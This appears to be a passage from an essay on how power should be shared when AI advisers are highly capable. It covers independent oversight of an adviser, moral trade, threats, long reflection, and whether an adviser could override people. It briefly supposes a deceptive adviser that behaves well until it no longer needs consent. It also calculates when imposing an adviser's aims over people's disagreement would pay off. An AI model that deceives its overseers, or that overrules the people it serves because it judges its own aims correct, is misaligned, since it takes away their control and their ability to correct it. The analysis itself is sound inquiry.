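A society could respond by having more people check the adviser, but whether that helps depends on what evidence they see. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of finding a hidden flaw. In the table's middle column, every checker has separate evidence. In the right-hand column, they all read the same records, which contain signs of the flaw in only 20% of cases. When the signs are there, each reader has a 50% chance of spotting them.

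| Number of checkers | Chance of finding the flaw with separate evidence | Chance with the same records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 20% |

If all the checkers rely on the same records, five do almost as well as five million. Three teams would do far better if each examined a different source, such as the training data, the model's internal workings or the effects of its advice. If each team had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time.

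Rost thinks the same problem could affect whole constitutions. Courts, legislatures and regulators normally check a government in different ways, so one can succeed where another fails. Under a ruler far more capable than anyone else, they would all depend on the same limited human ability to understand it, so they would tend to fail together. An advised democracy faces this danger too if judges, journalists and members of parliament all use one system to interpret evidence about it.

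Ordinary citizens have separate evidence about results. A pensioner doesn't need to understand the adviser to notice that her pension has stopped, and she may be the first to know. Because this knowledge is dispersed, many people can notice more problems than a few, which favours letting anyone complain. They also raise more false alarms. If one person in a thousand wrongly blames the adviser each year, a country of 50 million will have 50,000 mistaken complaints, and somebody other than the adviser has to be able to sort them.

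Citizens can judge an adviser's results only after they appear. A capable adviser with bad aims could keep everyone's pensions paid until it no longer needed their consent. A few specialists with deep access to the system may be more likely than millions of observers to catch such an adviser in time, but they can't stop it unless someone with the power to act listens to them.

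## Long-run outcomes when nobody knows which aims are right

Even if an AI adviser knew how to achieve any aim, people could still disagree about which aim to pursue. Some might want to restore every rainforest, and others to fill other planets with minds that feel only pleasure. Jury theorems help little here, because most people may lean towards the wrong aims. On the outcome-centred reading, some aims really are better than others, so it matters which distribution of power makes those aims most likely to be achieved.

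### A tenth of people with the right aims

Suppose that 10% of people hold the right aims, and that resources spent on any other aim produce nothing of value. If one person drawn at random rules, there is a 10% chance that everything goes to the right aims. If everyone controls an equal share, a tenth of the resources is certain to. Let v(s) be the value of devoting a share s to the right aims, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. The expected value is then

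0.1 × v(1) = 0.1 with a random ruler, and v(0.1) with equal shares

The table adds a committee of twelve people, also drawn at random, who divide the resources equally.

| Value is proportional to | One ruler | Committee of twelve | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| the share | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the square root of the share | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| the square of the share | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

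In the square root case the committee gets most of the benefit, because it has a 72% chance of including someone with the right aims. But twelve colleagues who all want the same things are no better than one ruler. Twelve is also too few if the right aims are rare. If only one person in 10,000 holds them, the committee's expected value is about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for everyone.

Equal shares are very different from majority rule. If the other 90% agree on a wrong aim and outvote the 10% on everything, the value is zero in every row, which is worse than under a random ruler. John (2025) therefore defends arrangements in which even very unusual values keep a place in the future, as a hedge against one wrong moral theory controlling everything.

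### Which questions fit which case

Value is proportional to resources if only the number of happy lives matters and each life counts equally. Ten galaxies full of happy lives are then worth ten times as much as one galaxy full.

The square root fits aims where the first resources do the most good. For example, a tenth of the world's income would be ample to end extreme poverty, and a small budget can preserve most of what we know about a dying language.

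The square roughly represents projects that achieve little until they are nearly complete. Half a sea wall may protect nobody, and a ban on a dangerous weapon may fail if only a tenth of countries obey it. Practical thresholds like these are common, although *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* says that moral views on which value grows faster than resources are very implausible. Such thresholds favour a single ruler only when most people don't want the project. If everyone wants the sea wall, people with different aims can pay for it together.

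Someone who thinks the three cases equally likely should still prefer equal shares, which average 0.14 against the ruler's 0.10.

### Bargains between people with different aims

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that bargaining is the most likely route to a very good future. They assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so people are unlikely to reach one by accident. They don't expect most people to adopt the right aims, but a minority might, and could then trade with the rest.

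In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would then estimate that the two campaign donations together are worth a net $500 to their own side, so both gain if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for their own campaign.

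Much larger bargains may be possible in space. Suppose most people want a pleasant human society throughout the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the minority gives up its claims in the Milky Way in exchange for the distant galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. A minority that starts with a tenth of the resources can then achieve far more than a tenth of the value.

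Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how many people must hold power for this to work. Most of them care little about distant galaxies, so the few who do can buy them cheaply. Some of these few have the right aims, and "rivals" want the same galaxies for something else. If each of the two groups makes up one person in 10,000, the expected share of the possible value with N randomly chosen holders of power is

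½ × (1 − 0.9998^N)

This is 0.0001 for one ruler, about 0.001 for twelve, 0.43 for 10,000 and 0.50 for 100,000. After trying several such models, the author puts the best number of deciders between 10,000 and a million, but thinks it is probably higher because the models leave out other dangers of concentrated power. The estimates depend heavily on guesses about how rare the right aims are. They also suggest that a large random assembly could do about as well as all of humanity, provided nobody could select its members for their views.

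Trade achieves less when both sides always want more of the same resources. Two groups that want to devote every galaxy to worshipping different gods have little to offer each other. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings that have both, but even a perfect combination only doubles what each side would get from half the resources.

Larger gains are possible if people share an aim, even one they each care about less. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy spent on simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as one spent on something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all simulate themselves. If they agree to spend everything on the shared aim, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of flourishing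 civilisations, which they value a thousand times as much. A dictator with the same preferences would have nobody to make this deal with.

But each person would do better still by letting the others pay for shared aims. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund those aims. The result also depends on people's preferences. A dictator who soon loses interest in running simulations of himself might spend more on shared aims than a million people who each satisfy their own wishes first.

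*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that moral trade matters only if some but not all people have correct views and those who do hold significant power, and suggests that this combination may be unlikely. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since MacAskill and Moorhouse count even one person in a million as a meaningful minority. The second is harder, because those people need something to trade with, and in a world run by a few they probably won't have it.

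### Threats

People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may wish Alice had never had any power. Forethought adds that people with the right aims may be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to people who make them.

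A few threats that people carry out could cancel a lot of good. In the first row of the table, equal shares produce a value of 0.1. If 1% of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit does ten times as much harm as a unit spent on the right aims does good, the harm is 0.1. The total then falls to zero. In the square root case, the total falls from 0.32 to 0.22, which is still better than a random ruler. A secure ruler has nobody to extort, though a cruel one could do the same harm without a threat.

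Another objection in the published criticism is that the future's value can never be negative in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse replies that they left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, and that he doesn't consider them very unlikely. The omission matters a great deal when comparing ways to share power, because some methods would give every aim a place in the future, including cruel ones.

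### Who ends up in charge

OscarD, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), pointed out that drawing fewer rulers at random only makes results more variable. A small group is more likely to contain nobody with the right aims, but also more likely to contain an unusually large share of such people. This variability is harmful only if extra resources for the right aims bring diminishing benefits, as in the square root case. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument he had intended.

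Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and OscarD added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average. Suppose that 10% of the public has the right aims but only 2% of those who would seize power do. A ruler from the second group has an expected value of 0.02, so equal shares are five times as good in the proportional case, and the ruler's advantage in the squared case shrinks from tenfold to twofold. Elections also favour people who want power, though candidates need some support from others to win.

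Many past rulers were cruel because they needed labour, wanted land or feared revolt, so a ruler with nothing left to fear might become kinder. But that ruler could also avoid criticism. Forethought suggests that people reflect better on their values when equals argue with them, and expects most of this benefit to come from having ten to a hundred people in power instead of one.

Persuasion can change the share of people who hold the right aims. If the odds that someone holds them rise by 10% each generation, that share will grow from a tenth to half in about 23 generations. OscarD hoped for this kind of slow, steady improvement. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones, even among people who reason very well. If the odds fell at a similar rate, only about one person in 80 would hold the right aims after the same period. A ruler who controls what people hear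 can prevent either change, but this is useful only if the ruler already has the right aims.

### Would good advice end the disagreement?

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people expect everyone to converge on the best aims eventually, and therefore think that even a single world ruler would have a good chance of choosing well. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, arguing that people now agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. Small differences in aims can lead to very different outcomes when people pursue them further, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best.

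If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, an adviser might discover them. But Forethought distinguishes people who want to do whatever turns out to be best from people who want particular things they happen to think are best, and the second group may not follow the adviser. For example, someone might suspect that after years of reflection they would give the money for their partner's birthday present to strangers, but still buy the present. If there are no moral facts, there is little reason to expect careful reflection to lead different people to the same conclusions.

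Wealth may not make people more altruistic either. Billionaires give away each year about 6% of what their fortunes could earn, and someone far richer might want to collect galaxies as a hobby. MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5–10% of the value it could have.

The published criticism is that reflection may not be the way to discover moral truths. If people perceive right and wrong through a moral sense that AI systems lack, relying on an AI adviser could be a grave mistake. Moorhouse sees no reason in principle why AI systems couldn't reason about morality as people do, but he notes that training them to do so is hard because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like.

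### Time to reflect and room to experiment

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the Long Reflection. It could last for centuries, and ordinary life would go on meanwhile.

The proposal makes sense if reflection raises the chance of a good future by more than the risks of waiting lower it. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of choosing the right aims today and a 30% chance after a century of reflection, but a 5% risk of ruin while it waits. Waiting then gives a 28.5% chance of a good future. Waiting would still be better than choosing now as long as reflection raised the chance of choosing well to more than about 10.5%.

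Somebody has to stop states and companies from settling the question first, for example by claiming other planets, but an authority strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to impose its own answer. *AI centralization and the One Ring* warns that someone with highly centralised power has a reason to keep it, because giving it away closes off options. It adds that the world would then be more likely to commit to one vision without deep reflection by people with different views.

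It is also unclear when to begin. In the discussion thread, one participant wanted to pause AI development immediately, partly to work out how AI could become a competent adviser on moral questions. Another replied that a pause would be much more useful, plausibly ten times more, once AI could help with that work.

People can also learn about aims by living by them. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called for "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life, short of harming others, and everyone can see how they turn out. His own youth was a kind of experiment. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that happiness is the only good and trained him to work for social reform. At twenty, Mill realised that achieving all his reforms wouldn't make him happy. He fell into a depression, found relief in Wordsworth's poems, and came to give feeling a larger place in his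 idea of a good life.

This is a reason for people to hold real power over their own lives. An adviser could describe a thousand possible communities, but people might not learn from a description how they would feel after twenty years in one. A ruler could let people try living in such communities, but might end one just when it began to challenge the ruler's beliefs.

Experiments can't settle some questions about aims. People grow used to bad conditions, and future engineers might design digital minds that never complain about being servants. Nobody can ask people who will never exist whether it would have been better to create them. Experiments are better at revealing ways of life that are clearly good or bad than at finding the best possible future. One critic in the discussion thread would accept this limit, preferring steady improvements to aiming at a narrow target that humanity will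 probably miss.

### The case for fewer hands

When many groups hold power, nobody may end up choosing the future. If star systems belong to whoever reaches them first, every group has to expand as fast as it can or lose its share. The future then goes to the groups that expand fastest, whatever their aims.

Spreading power among more people also increases the number who might do something catastrophic. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being both able and willing to destroy everything, the chance that at least one of them is comes to 1% with 10,000 people and 63% with a million. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do this, but in its model that includes such people, going beyond about 10,000 holders of power does more harm than good.

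Large groups can also fail to reach a decision. Suppose a plan needs everyone's consent and each party has an independent 99% chance of agreeing. Twelve parties will all agree 89% of the time, but 200 will all agree only 13% of the time. Majority voting avoids this deadlock, but it lets the majority ban things that a minority values very highly.

A compromise may also be poor but permanent. The parties might agree to leave most of space empty because nobody objects strongly enough. Forethought points out that the timing of a bargain can greatly change the result. People who aren't yet rich may gladly give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but once they have that life, they may want the galaxies too. An early deal could therefore leave more for people with large-scale aims, but it would also bind everyone before they had reflected much. Renegotiation clauses would help, although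 they make the original deal worth less to those who gave something up for it.

### If the adviser found the right aims

Suppose the adviser announces that it has discovered the right aims, and most people disagree. It could impose those aims, or people could keep their equal shares and listen to its arguments. In the second case, suppose 10% of people already hold the right aims and the adviser persuades 40% of people, spread evenly across existing views, whether or not it is right. The share holding the right aims then rises to 46% if the adviser is right and falls to 6% if it is wrong.

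In the square root case, equal shares are then worth 0.68 if the adviser is right and 0.24 if it is wrong. Imposing the adviser's aims is worth 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so imposition has the higher expected value if the adviser has more than about a 43% chance of being right. In the proportional case, a 10% chance is enough. Someone who judges decisions by their outcomes and trusts the adviser therefore has a strong reason to let it overrule people, but someone who judges decisions by how they are made can object however sure the adviser is.

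This comparison treats both choices as final. If people keep their power, they can still adopt the adviser's aims later, but they may be unable to undo a mistake once it has been imposed on them. The evidence that the adviser is right will be weak, since no later event can confirm a claim about ultimate aims. The adviser's followers could first live by its aims using their own resources, while everyone else watches what happens.

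That works for aims that people can pursue separately, but much less well if the adviser concludes that a common practice terribly wrongs beings who can't speak for themselves. People slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. If the adviser were right that this is a catastrophe, spending a century on patient persuasion could let it happen to trillions more animals.
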